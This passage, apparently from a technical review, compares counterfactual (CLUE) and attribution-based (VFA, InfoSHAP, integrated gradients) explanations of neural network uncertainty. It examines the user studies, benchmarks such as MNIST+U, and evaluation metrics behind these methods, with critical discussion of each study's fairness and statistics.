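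The second objection, that these methods are "difficult to retrofit for uncertainty", has not held up well either, since VFA and InfoSHAP both apply Shapley values to uncertainty. There are now enough such methods that Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues have adapted a general framework for evaluating explanations to cover them. But Antorán and colleagues also tried versions of SHAP that use a network's internal workings, and got very noisy explanations. They suspect the noise came from disagreement between the network's many sets of weights. If so, it could also affect explanations of uncertainty from a large Bayesian network.

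Their third objection, that attribution methods can't add anything to the input, still holds. The user could look at the baseline to see what might fill an empty region, but if the baseline resembles the input and makes the network confident, as the one Perez and colleagues use does, it is itself a counterfactual.

### Ranking every feature

CLUE may leave an influential feature unchanged because changing another feature is enough. Suppose a network's uncertainty about a loan applicant is 0.3. Raising the income by one unit would remove all of it, and lengthening the credit history by one unit would remove 0.25. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of change, CLUE would raise the income and stop, since no uncertainty would remain. The user would not see that credit history matters almost as much. An attribution would give both features a score, so the user could rank them.

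Attributions can also show which features lower the uncertainty. For example, an applicant's unusual job might add 0.5 to the uncertainty, while a long credit history subtracts 0.3. CLUE would probably change the job and leave the credit history alone. The signs in CLUE's difference images show whether to add or remove ink, not whether the existing ink raises or lowers the uncertainty. For their benchmark, Iversen and colleagues turned CLUE's output into attributions by taking the absolute change in each feature, which discards the direction of the change.

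Attributions are also easier to average over a dataset. Iversen and colleagues suggest using such averages to detect unwanted shortcuts in how a model estimates its uncertainty, such as spurious correlations or biases. Averaging counterfactual changes works less well, because closing a gap in one digit and opening a gap in another can cancel out. Absolute changes don't cancel, but their average would still describe only the inputs that have a counterfactual, which are normally the uncertain ones.

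### Explaining why a network is confident

CLUE can show little about an input if the network is already confident about it because, as Antorán and colleagues note, the nearest input with low uncertainty is then the input itself. An attribution can still explain the confidence if the baseline has a higher uncertainty. For example, if the average entropy in a dataset is 0.4 bits and an input has an entropy of 0.05 bits, the attributions relative to the average add up to −0.35 bits. The features with the largest negative attributions are the main reasons for the network's confidence. If the network were also certain about the baseline, the attributions would add up to almost zero.

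This limitation comes from CLUE's aim of lowering uncertainty, not from counterfactuals in general. Le and colleagues also look for changes that would make a model less confident. If $C(x)$ is the confidence score for the input and $T$ is a lower score that the user chooses, they minimise

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_{1,w} + \lvert C(x') - T \rvert$$

over new inputs $x'$ whose score is below $T$ and whose predicted class is the same as before. The first term is an L1 distance that weights each feature according to how much it varies in the data. For the service worker, they set $T$ to 45%, and the changes of occupation bring the score below it. The reader learns that this occupation is part of the reason for the model's confidence.

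Le and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple model with few features, and needed no generative model. Reversing CLUE's search would probably be harder for images. A clear 9 can become ambiguous in many ways, and the decoder can produce malformed digits that make the network uncertain. A search for high uncertainty could easily end at a malformed digit, which would explain nothing about the original image.

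### Why neither explanation shows cause and effect

The COMPAS candidates show how the network responds to different inputs, not what would have happened to the woman if her life had been different. If she had been younger, for example, she might also have had a different criminal record. Working out such consequences requires causal assumptions, which CLUE doesn't make. Its decoder changes features together according to correlations in the data, which need not reflect causes. Attributions have the same limitation. A large share attributed to sex would mean that the network's uncertainty depends on the recorded sex, not that being a woman makes someone's behaviour harder to predict.

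A counterfactual of this kind isn't advice either. Antorán and colleagues remark that telling loan applicants they would have been approved at the age of −10 is of little use. A VAE should prevent impossible ages, but telling a woman of 50 that the network would be more certain about a man of 40 is hardly more useful. She might not benefit from the added certainty, because Antorán and colleagues report that CLUE never changed the predicted class on COMPAS. The network would only become more certain of its existing prediction, which could be that she will reoffend.

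For the developer, though, the same counterfactual is useful for diagnosis. The developer can check whether the training data contain too few older women charged with felonies, or whether outcomes for such women really are more varied. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would help to decide between these two explanations.

Counterfactual methods meant to give advice can forbid changes to certain features. In a study of house prices, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*) kept each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status fixed. Fixing age and sex in the COMPAS case would rule out every candidate except A, and the developer would no longer learn that the network's uncertainty depends on those features.

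### Did CLUE help people predict uncertainty?

The main user study by Antorán and colleagues used COMPAS and a dataset of law students' academic performance. Each of its 18 questions showed one case the network was uncertain about, one it was certain about, and a new case. Participants had to say whether the network would be certain about the new case.

In one COMPAS question, participants saw that the network was uncertain about a young white man who had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. It was certain about a young black man who had never reoffended and had no prior convictions. The new case was a young Hispanic man who differed from the second man only in race, so a participant could guess that the network would be certain about him too.

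The survey had four versions, which differed only in where the certain examples came from. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each version. In the first, CLUE generated the certain examples from the uncertain ones. In the second, a person who hadn't seen the new cases picked similar certain examples from real data. The third used random certain examples. The fourth used local sensitivity, which changes the uncertain example by a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty.

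| Certain example from | All questions | New case was certain | New case was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Human choice | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Almost all of CLUE's advantage comes from the new cases that the network was certain about. Judging from the percentages, there were ten of these and eight uncertain ones. Participants tended to answer "uncertain" whatever they saw. With random examples, they got every uncertain case right but wrongly called 69% of the certain cases uncertain. This is probably partly because an earlier participant had paired each new case with a similar uncertain example, so the new cases tended to look like the uncertain ones. Only CLUE's examples helped participants identify more than half of the certain cases correctly.

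The differences are large, and CLUE's advantage over each alternative was highly statistically significant. However, the tests assume that the answers are independent, and Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. Each group's 180 answers came from ten people, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest.

The study also provides little evidence about attribution, since it didn't test SHAP or integrated gradients. Local sensitivity is based on a gradient, but participants saw the altered case, not a ranking of the features. The poor result for local sensitivity therefore shows that following the gradient for one step produces bad counterfactuals, but not how well people would have done with a list of attributions.

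### Later user studies

Le and colleagues ran a larger study of counterfactuals that explain a model's confidence, with 180 participants recruited online. Half worked with the income data and half with data on whether employees would leave a company. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and participants could say they didn't have enough information.

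One group saw examples like those for the service worker, another saw graphs of how the score changes as one feature varies, and a control group saw no explanation. In both domains, the groups with explanations did significantly better than the control group, and examples and graphs did not differ significantly. But the control group saw only the people's features and the predicted class, never a confidence score, so some of the advantage may have come simply from seeing the scores.

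The participants' comments suggest that people can miss a trend when they are shown individual examples. In one question, the model was more confident that an employee would leave if the employee's daily pay rate was lower. The options were 200, 201 and 247. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example, although the trend pointed to 200. The graphs made such trends easier to see, but many participants were unwilling to extend a trend beyond the range on the graph.

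Conversely, the study of medical experts by Wang, Duell and colleagues tested an attribution of uncertainty but no counterfactual. No published study seems to have directly compared the two ways of explaining uncertainty.

In the closest comparison, which concerns explanations of predictions, Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Each person saw either no explanation, SHAP values, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, although the abstract calls the design within-subjects. The point counterfactual showed one set of changes that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000, while the interval counterfactual gave a range for each feature.

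In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's estimate along with the explanation. Only the group with intervals made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. The groups with point counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and SHAP values (p = 0.16) also made better estimates, but not significantly. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that any of them is better than the others, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. In the next 20 trials, participants tried to predict the model's estimate themselves, and no explanation helped significantly.

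In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement. Those who had seen intervals relied on the model more often than the control group, but this difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

Intervals could also help explain uncertainty, because they would show the range of values for which a network is confident instead of a single confident input. Röber and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lucic and colleagues that came close to this. It explained large prediction errors by giving the ranges in which the most important features would have to fall for the model's prediction to have high confidence. Participants answered about 81% of the questions correctly, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the ranges helped.

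## Which explanations were more accurate when tested?

A user study can't show whether an explanation is accurate, because people can learn to predict a network's uncertainty from an explanation that gives the wrong reasons for it. Checking accuracy directly requires knowing which features cause the uncertainty, and ordinary datasets don't record which features make their labels noisy. Researchers have therefore either built test data with known sources of noise or altered the features that an explanation highlights and measured how the uncertainty changed.

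### Checking counterfactuals against a known source of data

A counterfactual can make a network confident for a bad reason, as the low-entropy static does. Antorán and colleagues test for this by using a generative model as the source of the data, because they can then look up the true probability of every label. The test has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on a real dataset, so that it learns which inputs occur and which labels go with them.
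2. Draw artificial inputs and labels from this model, and use them to train a Bayesian network and CLUE's VAE.
3. Draw more artificial inputs, select those about which the network is uncertain, and produce a counterfactual for each.
4. Look up how uncertain the label of each counterfactual is under the generative model from step 1.

Suppose the generative model gives an ambiguous digit a 50% chance of the label "4" and a 50% chance of "9", and CLUE changes it into one with a 99% chance of "9". The true entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits, so the change removed real ambiguity. The generative model would probably not give a clear label to static that fools only the Bayesian network, so the true entropy would stay high.

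Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, so the generative model can't supply its true value. Antorán and colleagues instead measure how much the network's prediction error falls, treating the generative model's most likely label as correct.

A counterfactual should also stay close to the original. Each method has a setting that trades this closeness against the uncertainty it removes, such as CLUE's distance weight $\lambda_x$. Antorán and colleagues try many values and keep the best compromise, which they score with

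$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{(1-r)^2 + c^2}$$

Here $r$ is the uncertainty removed and $c$ is the size of the change, each as a fraction of the largest value that CLUE or U-FIDO reached. The best possible score is 0. A method that removes 60% of the uncertainty with 20% of the largest change scores 0.32, and one that leaves the input unchanged scores 0.71. Each cell in the table gives the epistemic score followed by the aleatoric score.

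| Dataset (features) | CLUE | U-FIDO | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (4) | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.51 | 0.70, 0.67 |
| COMPAS (7) | 0.71, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.31 | 0.71, 0.13 |
| Wine (11) | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.02 | 0.69, 0.03 |
| Credit (23) | 0.52, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.50 |
| MNIST (784) | 0.26, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.68 |

CLUE was clearly best on MNIST, where local sensitivity did hardly better than leaving the digits unchanged. Results on the other datasets were mixed. Across all ten comparisons, CLUE and U-FIDO each came first four times and local sensitivity once. In the tenth, epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, all three methods scored the same as an unchanged input. The results support CLUE for inputs with many features, but U-FIDO seems at least as good for inputs with only a few.

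A second version of the test penalizes a counterfactual for a fall in its probability under the generative model, instead of for its distance from the original. Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE did best in eight of the ten tasks, but by their scores it won six and tied in one.

The test could favour CLUE, because the data come from a VAE and CLUE's generator is also a VAE. Antorán and colleagues reply that VAEs are flexible enough for this to give little advantage. They add that CLUE's VAE models only the inputs, while the true uncertainty depends on how the labels relate to the inputs. U-FIDO also uses a VAE, so any advantage should help both methods.

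This reply doesn't fully address the concern that the test favors CLUE. The artificial digits are generated from codes of only 8 numbers, and CLUE's VAE uses codes of 20, so the VAE should reproduce them more easily than real handwriting. Reconstruction error is the main objection to CLUE, and it is probably unusually small in this test. U-FIDO benefits less because it keeps most of the original pixels.

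On real data, Antorán and colleagues measured how much the network's own uncertainty fell and how far each counterfactual was from the nearest training example. On MNIST, CLUE lowered the entropy by 0.63 and U-FIDO by 0.41, and CLUE's digits were also closer to the training examples than U-FIDO's. Local sensitivity lowered the entropy by 0.60, but its digits were much further from the training examples. On COMPAS, however, CLUE lowered the entropy by only 0.014 on average, although every input it tried to explain had an entropy above 0.2.

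### Finding the features that cause the noise

The benchmark by Iversen and colleagues compares CLUE with attribution methods. Their synthetic regression data has 75 independent random features. Seventy of them determine the mean of the target, and the standard deviation of its noise depends on the other five, their squares and their products.

CLUE and the versions of VFA explain the same network, which was trained on 32,000 examples. InfoSHAP explains a collection of decision trees instead, so its results also depend on how well the trees learned the noise.

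Two metrics compare an explanation with the known answer. Rank accuracy is the share of the five noise features that appear among the five highest attributions. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that goes to the noise features. Suppose a method gives 0.10 to each noise feature and 0.05 to each of the other 70. The noise features take the top five places, so the rank accuracy is 1. But they receive 0.5 out of a total of 4, so the mass accuracy is 0.125. A random ranking would average a rank accuracy of 5/75, about 0.07, and equal attributions would give the same value for mass accuracy.

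Iversen and colleagues first averaged the absolute attributions over 200 test inputs to test whether the methods could find the general causes of the noise. They did this for the most uncertain, random and least uncertain inputs. The table gives rank accuracy and then mass accuracy.

| Method | Most uncertain | Random | Least uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFA, Shapley values | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.62 |
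| VFA, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.98, 0.19 |
| VFA, relevance propagation | 1.00, 0.48 | 0.97, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.23 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60, 0.11 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.11 |
| CLUE | 0.85, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.06 |

VFA found almost all the noise features for every group of inputs. CLUE found most of them for the most uncertain inputs, where it did better than InfoSHAP, but for the other groups it was no better than a random ranking. Even in CLUE's best result, the average noise feature received only about 20% more attribution than the average irrelevant one (a mass accuracy of 0.08).

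A difference this small can appear in an average over 200 inputs without being noticeable in any single explanation, so Iversen and colleagues also computed the accuracy for each test input separately. For this test, they added three real datasets: red wine quality, Ailerons (a regression benchmark with 40 features) and law-school performance. Nobody knows what causes the noise in these datasets, so they gave each one five extra features and made the noise they added to the target depend on those features.

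In the simple setting, the standard deviation of the added noise is the absolute value of the sum of the five features. In the complex setting, the standard deviation follows the formula with squares and products. This setting also uses 50 copies of every real training example, each with fresh noise, so that the models have enough data to learn from. The table gives the rank accuracy for the simple setting first, then the complex one.

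| Method | Red wine | Ailerons | Law school | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFA, Shapley values | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.70 |
| VFA, relevance propagation | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.67 | 0.81, 0.73 | 0.75, 0.41 |
| VFA, integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.38 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.41, 0.72 | 0.52, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.49 |
| CLUE | 0.38, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.07, 0.07 |

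VFA with Shapley values was best or tied for best in every column of the results table. VFA's accuracy depended heavily on the attribution tool, since the other two versions found only about 40% of the noise features in the complex synthetic data. InfoSHAP matched the best method on two of the datasets once they were enlarged.

CLUE scored 0.07 on the synthetic data, the same as a random ranking would. On the other datasets, it usually did much better than chance, which is 0.31 for the 16 features of the wine data and 0.11 for the 45 features of Ailerons. On the enlarged wine data, it did slightly better than VFA with relevance propagation or integrated gradients.

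A score below 1 doesn't always indicate an error. If one of the five noise features is near its baseline value for some input, it contributes almost nothing to the difference from the baseline, and a correct attribution will rank it low. But this affects all versions of VFA about equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Are the explanations stable and faithful?

Similar inputs should get similar explanations. To measure this kind of robustness, Iversen and colleagues take an input $x$, make many slightly altered copies $x'$, and record the largest change in the explanation $e$ relative to the change in the input:

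$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

The robustness test used 200 test inputs per dataset and, for continuous features, 100 altered copies of each input. VFA with Shapley values or integrated gradients was usually the most robust, although the ranking of the methods varied between datasets.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Doubling every attribution doubles $L$, and the methods use different units. CLUE's numbers are changes in the features, VFA's are contributions to a variance, and InfoSHAP's are contributions to a logarithm. $L$ would also be 0, a perfect score, for a method that gave the same explanation for every input.

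Iversen and colleagues test an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether the uncertainty estimate depends on the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the estimate is good, inputs with higher predicted variance should have larger squared errors. They measure the rank correlation between the two, add random noise to the three features with the highest average attribution, and compute the variance again. The score is the change in correlation, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.24 gives −0.16. More negative scores are better because they mean that the estimate relied on those features.

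| Method | Red wine | Ailerons | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFA, Shapley values | 0.003 | −0.171 | −0.158 |
| VFA, integrated gradients | −0.001 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| VFA, relevance propagation | −0.004 | −0.083 | −0.154 |
| InfoSHAP | −0.001 | −0.099 | −0.082 |
| CLUE | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.009 |

VFA did best again, and CLUE's top three features hardly mattered to the estimate. These scores come from the wine and Ailerons data without added noise features, so they don't depend on artificial noise. None of the methods worked on the wine data, which has only 1,599 examples. Iversen and colleagues suggest that this is too little data for a network to learn the noise, let alone for a method to explain it. The test also covers only the average ranking of the features, so it provides little evidence about explanations of single inputs.

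### Two digits in one image

For images, Iversen and colleagues created MNIST+U, a set of 500,000 pictures that each contain two handwritten digits in different corners. The target is a random number whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey digit. An explanation of the uncertainty should therefore highlight only the grey digit.

| Method | Attribution on grey digit | Attribution on white digit | Rank accuracy for grey digit |
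|---|---|---|---|
| VFA, relevance propagation | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| VFA, DeepSHAP | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| CLUE | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| VFA, integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Relevance propagation was far more accurate than the other methods. Integrated gradients, which had done well on the tabular data, assigned more attribution to the wrong digit than to the right one. Iversen and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that integrated gradients highlights single pixels in images instead of the patterns behind a prediction. The baseline may also have contributed. If it was black, each pixel's attribution was multiplied by its brightness, which favours the white digit over the grey one. A black baseline would also explain why the black background received no attribution.

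CLUE did better on images than on the synthetic table. One attribution tool was still more accurate, but CLUE's rank accuracy was slightly higher than that of VFA with DeepSHAP or integrated gradients, so these results don't show that attribution is generally more accurate than CLUE on images. Iversen and colleagues recommend choosing the tool by testing faithfulness on held-out data, which seems necessary given how much the order of the tools changed between tables and images.

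### Was the comparison fair to CLUE?

Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE only to inputs above an uncertainty threshold, while the benchmark also applied it to random and confident inputs. CLUE's rank accuracies of 0.05 and 0.02 on those inputs therefore partly reflect a task it wasn't designed for, and its 0.85 on the most uncertain inputs is the fairer figure. VFA's success on confident inputs is still an advantage for anyone who wants to know why a network is confident.

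The benchmark also scores each counterfactual only by the absolute change in each feature, so it counts the small reconstruction errors that CLUE's display rules would hide. Comparing the counterfactual with the VAE's reconstruction instead of the original input would have isolated the changes the search made. This would probably have raised CLUE's scores, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Rank accuracy is a strict criterion for counterfactuals. Suppose the five noise features are 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the standard deviation is the absolute value of their sum, which is 2. Lowering the first feature from 2 to 0 removes all the noise. This single change fully achieves what CLUE is designed to do, but under rank accuracy it may count as finding only one of the five noise features. This strictness can't explain the score of 0.07 on the synthetic data, however, because reliably finding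 one feature would already give at least 0.2.

Reconstruction error is a more likely cause. A VAE exploits relationships between features. If a dataset gives a person's height in both centimetres and inches, the code needs only one number for both. But if two features are independent, a single number can in practice preserve only about half of their variation. The 75 synthetic features are all independent, so a code with fewer than 75 numbers has to discard some information. The resulting errors would be spread over all the features and could easily be larger than the changes made by the search. This fits Iversen and colleagues' observation that CLUE gave every feature a similar importance. They don't state the length of CLUE's code, so we can't tell how much information it had to discard.

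Independent features also remove the reason for using a VAE. Every combination of values is realistic, so CLUE could have changed the features directly without leaving the data manifold. Independence helps Shapley values, however, because filling in missing features without regard to the others can't create an impossible input. On real data, impossible inputs are one of the method's main risks.

The real datasets and the images are therefore a better test of CLUE than the synthetic table. CLUE did better on them, but VFA with Shapley values still beat it by a wide margin on every real table, and relevance propagation did the same on the images. The unfairness of the synthetic test probably explains CLUE's chance-level score there, but not the whole gap between CLUE and the other methods.

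All of these results concern aleatoric uncertainty in regression, so they provide no evidence about CLUE's explanations of epistemic uncertainty, which VFA can't explain. Every test of accuracy also used artificial noise, caused by features that never affect the mean. Iversen and colleagues kept these features separate from the ones that determine the mean to make the right answer unambiguous, and they acknowledge that real noise may follow more complicated patterns.

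### Why did plain attribution do badly elsewhere?

Perez and colleagues concluded that attribution methods perform poorly when applied directly to uncertainty, so they added counterfactuals and a generative model. Iversen and colleagues found that applying the methods directly worked well. The two studies tested different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

The studies differed partly in what they explained. Perez and colleagues attributed the entropy of a classifier, which is a function of the class probabilities and so depends closely on the prediction. With two classes, as in their tests on faces, the gradient of the entropy ranks the pixels exactly as the gradient of the prediction does. Iversen and colleagues attributed a separate variance output, which the network had learned specifically to estimate the noise. For their images, the network also computed the mean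 and the variance in separate layers. An attribution method therefore had little need to separate the influences on the variance from those on the mean, because the variance layers did not have to respond to the white digit to estimate the noise.

The two studies also used different data. Most of the successes in the IJCAI benchmark are on tables with standardised or random features, where zero is a natural baseline. Perez and colleagues used only images, where a black or white baseline hides important pixels and the path from the baseline passes through unrealistic images. The two studies' results on images are more alike than their conclusions suggest, since integrated gradients was also the weakest version of VFA on MNIST+U. Relevance propagation was the only tool that did very well on MNIST+U, and Perez and colleagues didn't test it.

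The metrics also measure different kinds of success. The blurring test measures how much a classifier's entropy falls when the highlighted pixels are blurred, while rank and mass accuracy measure whether an explanation found the features that generated the noise. A correct explanation can do badly in the blurring test. On MNIST+U, blurring the grey digit would remove the cause of the noise, but the network might predict any variance for a blurred digit because its training data contained none.

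"Poorly" meant in comparison with the generative method of Perez and colleagues, which Iversen and colleagues didn't include in their benchmark. In both studies, plain integrated gradients usually did better than CLUE's difference maps, including on 14 of the 15 scores that Perez and colleagues report and in most columns of the IJCAI tables. Both studies therefore suggest that the difference between an input and its counterfactual is a poor substitute for an attribution, but they don't show that the counterfactual itself is inaccurate.

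### Eight metrics for one explanation

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues argue that studies of uncertainty attributions are hard to compare because nearly every one uses its own metrics. They start from Co-12, a list of twelve desirable properties that Nauta and colleagues compiled for explanations of predictions. They adapt four of these to uncertainty (correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness) and add conveyance. The result is eight metrics:

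- Feature flipping measures correctness by replacing the highest-ranked features and recording how the uncertainty changes.
- Repeatability measures consistency by explaining the same input several times with different random seeds. Two of the metrics are versions of this, one comparing the attributions by cosine similarity and the other by rank correlation.
- Relative input stability measures continuity by comparing the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input. It uses only altered inputs whose uncertainty is nearly the same as the original's.
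- Complexity measures compactness as the entropy of the attributions, which is lowest when a few features receive nearly everything.
- Relative rank improvement measures conveyance by making one feature abnormal and checking whether it rises in the ranking.
- Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the attributions with a theoretical approximation, again by both cosine similarity and rank correlation.

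They applied these metrics to covariance-based attributions, using only the diagonal of the matrix. The disagreement came from either dropout or dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of random neurons. The table shows the dropout results for wine quality, a dataset with 11 features.

| Metric | Better | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
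|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, ranks | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
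| Conveyance similarity, cosine | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, ranks | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients did well on most metrics, as did a simpler method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. Sampled Shapley values and LIME did badly. Schiller and colleagues expected this, because the covariance method counts random variation from these tools' sampling as uncertainty. They included both tools to see whether the metrics would detect the problem.

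This also explains why Shapley values came last here but first in the IJCAI benchmark. VFA computes the Shapley values of one variance output, where sampling adds only a small error to each value. In the covariance method, that error becomes part of the quantity being measured. This effect can be severe. With 11 features, the Shapley version's complexity score was 2.378, close to the maximum of $\ln 11$ (about 2.40), which means it divided the uncertainty almost equally among all of them.

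How repeatable sampled Shapley values appear depends heavily on the metric. They look almost as repeatable as integrated gradients by cosine similarity, but by rank correlation, two runs on the same wine agree no better than chance. Suppose one run gives three features the attributions (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and the next gives (0.9, 1.0, 1.1). The cosine similarity is 0.99, because both lists are nearly uniform, but the rank correlation is −0.5. A user who wants to know which feature matters most would get a different answer from each run.

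Ranking the explanations by relative input stability gave the wrong result, since sampled Shapley values scored best. An explanation that is mostly sampling noise may well change little from one input to the next. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme cases dominated the average score, so the average is a poor summary.

### Does added uncertainty reach the attributions?

The two tests of conveyance work quite differently. For relative rank improvement, Schiller and colleagues set one feature of a wine to four standard deviations above its average, explain the uncertainty again and compute

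$$\text{RRI} = \frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}}$$

where rank 1 is the highest attribution. A feature that moves from eighth to second place scores 0.75. One that falls from second to eighth scores −3, so a fall can count for far more than a rise. They change each feature in turn and average the results.

Because of this asymmetry, a negative average doesn't necessarily mean the abnormal features fell in the ranking. With 11 features, the average would be about 0.73 if the abnormal feature always came first, −0.65 if its new rank were random, and −2.02 if it always came last. The scores of about 0.72 for integrated gradients and relevance propagation are therefore almost perfect. The −0.50 for sampled Shapley values is close to random, although Schiller and colleagues interpret it as a fall in rank. LIME scored −2.01, so it put the abnormal feature last nearly every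 time.

On MNIST, they inverted the colours of random patches, and every method's average score was negative, from −0.14 to −0.44. They suspect that this alteration may be unsuitable, and the asymmetry is another reason not to take these scores as proof that the explanations failed.

For conveyance similarity, they work out what the attributions should be from the known randomness of dropout. If each neuron is switched off with probability $p$, the expected uncertainty attribution of feature $i$ is roughly

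$$\hat u_i = p(1-p)\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2 a_j^2$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $e_i$ is the ordinary attribution of feature $i$. With $p = 0.2$, a neuron whose output is 3 and whose derivative is 0.5 contributes 0.36. The metric measures how closely the actual attributions match these values.

With dropconnect, integrated gradients and relevance propagation both had cosine similarities of 0.98 or more on both datasets. But dropconnect was applied only to the last layer of each network, where this kind of approximation is likely to hold. With dropout throughout the fully connected layers, the similarity for integrated gradients on MNIST was only 0.55. A low score can therefore result from a poor approximation rather than a poor explanation.

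The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that the measures capture different aspects of the same property. One compares the attributions with what a person would expect of an abnormal feature, and the other with the mathematics of dropout. The low correlation could also mean that "conveyance" covers two separate properties.

### Which metrics can be trusted?

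Schiller and colleagues also tested the metrics, including whether each one ranks the explanation methods in the same order from one input to the next, measured by the average rank correlation between inputs. Both versions of conveyance similarity passed on both datasets, with correlations of about 0.8. The correlation fell from 0.62 on the wine data to 0.03 on MNIST for relative rank improvement, and from 0.85 to 0.26 for feature flipping.

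They conclude that no single metric is sufficient. To choose between methods, they favour complexity, the rank version of repeatability, and conveyance similarity, because these produced the most stable rankings. But none of the three directly shows that an explanation is right. A method that attributed the uncertainty to the same irrelevant feature every time would be perfectly repeatable and as simple as possible.

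Feature flipping is their only test of correctness, and it is among the least reliable tests on images. They point out that replacing a feature can move the input away from the training data and create new uncertainty, which worsens the explanation's score. The blurring tests have the same weakness. Rank and mass accuracy avoid it because they don't alter the input, but they require data whose noise has a known cause.

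Schiller and colleagues ran small experiments, with 100 inputs in each of five rounds on two datasets, and describe them as illustrations of the framework. They tested neither CLUE nor VFA. Most of the metrics would work for VFA with little change, but conveyance similarity applies only to the covariance method. Using the metrics on CLUE would again require reducing each counterfactual to a list of differences.
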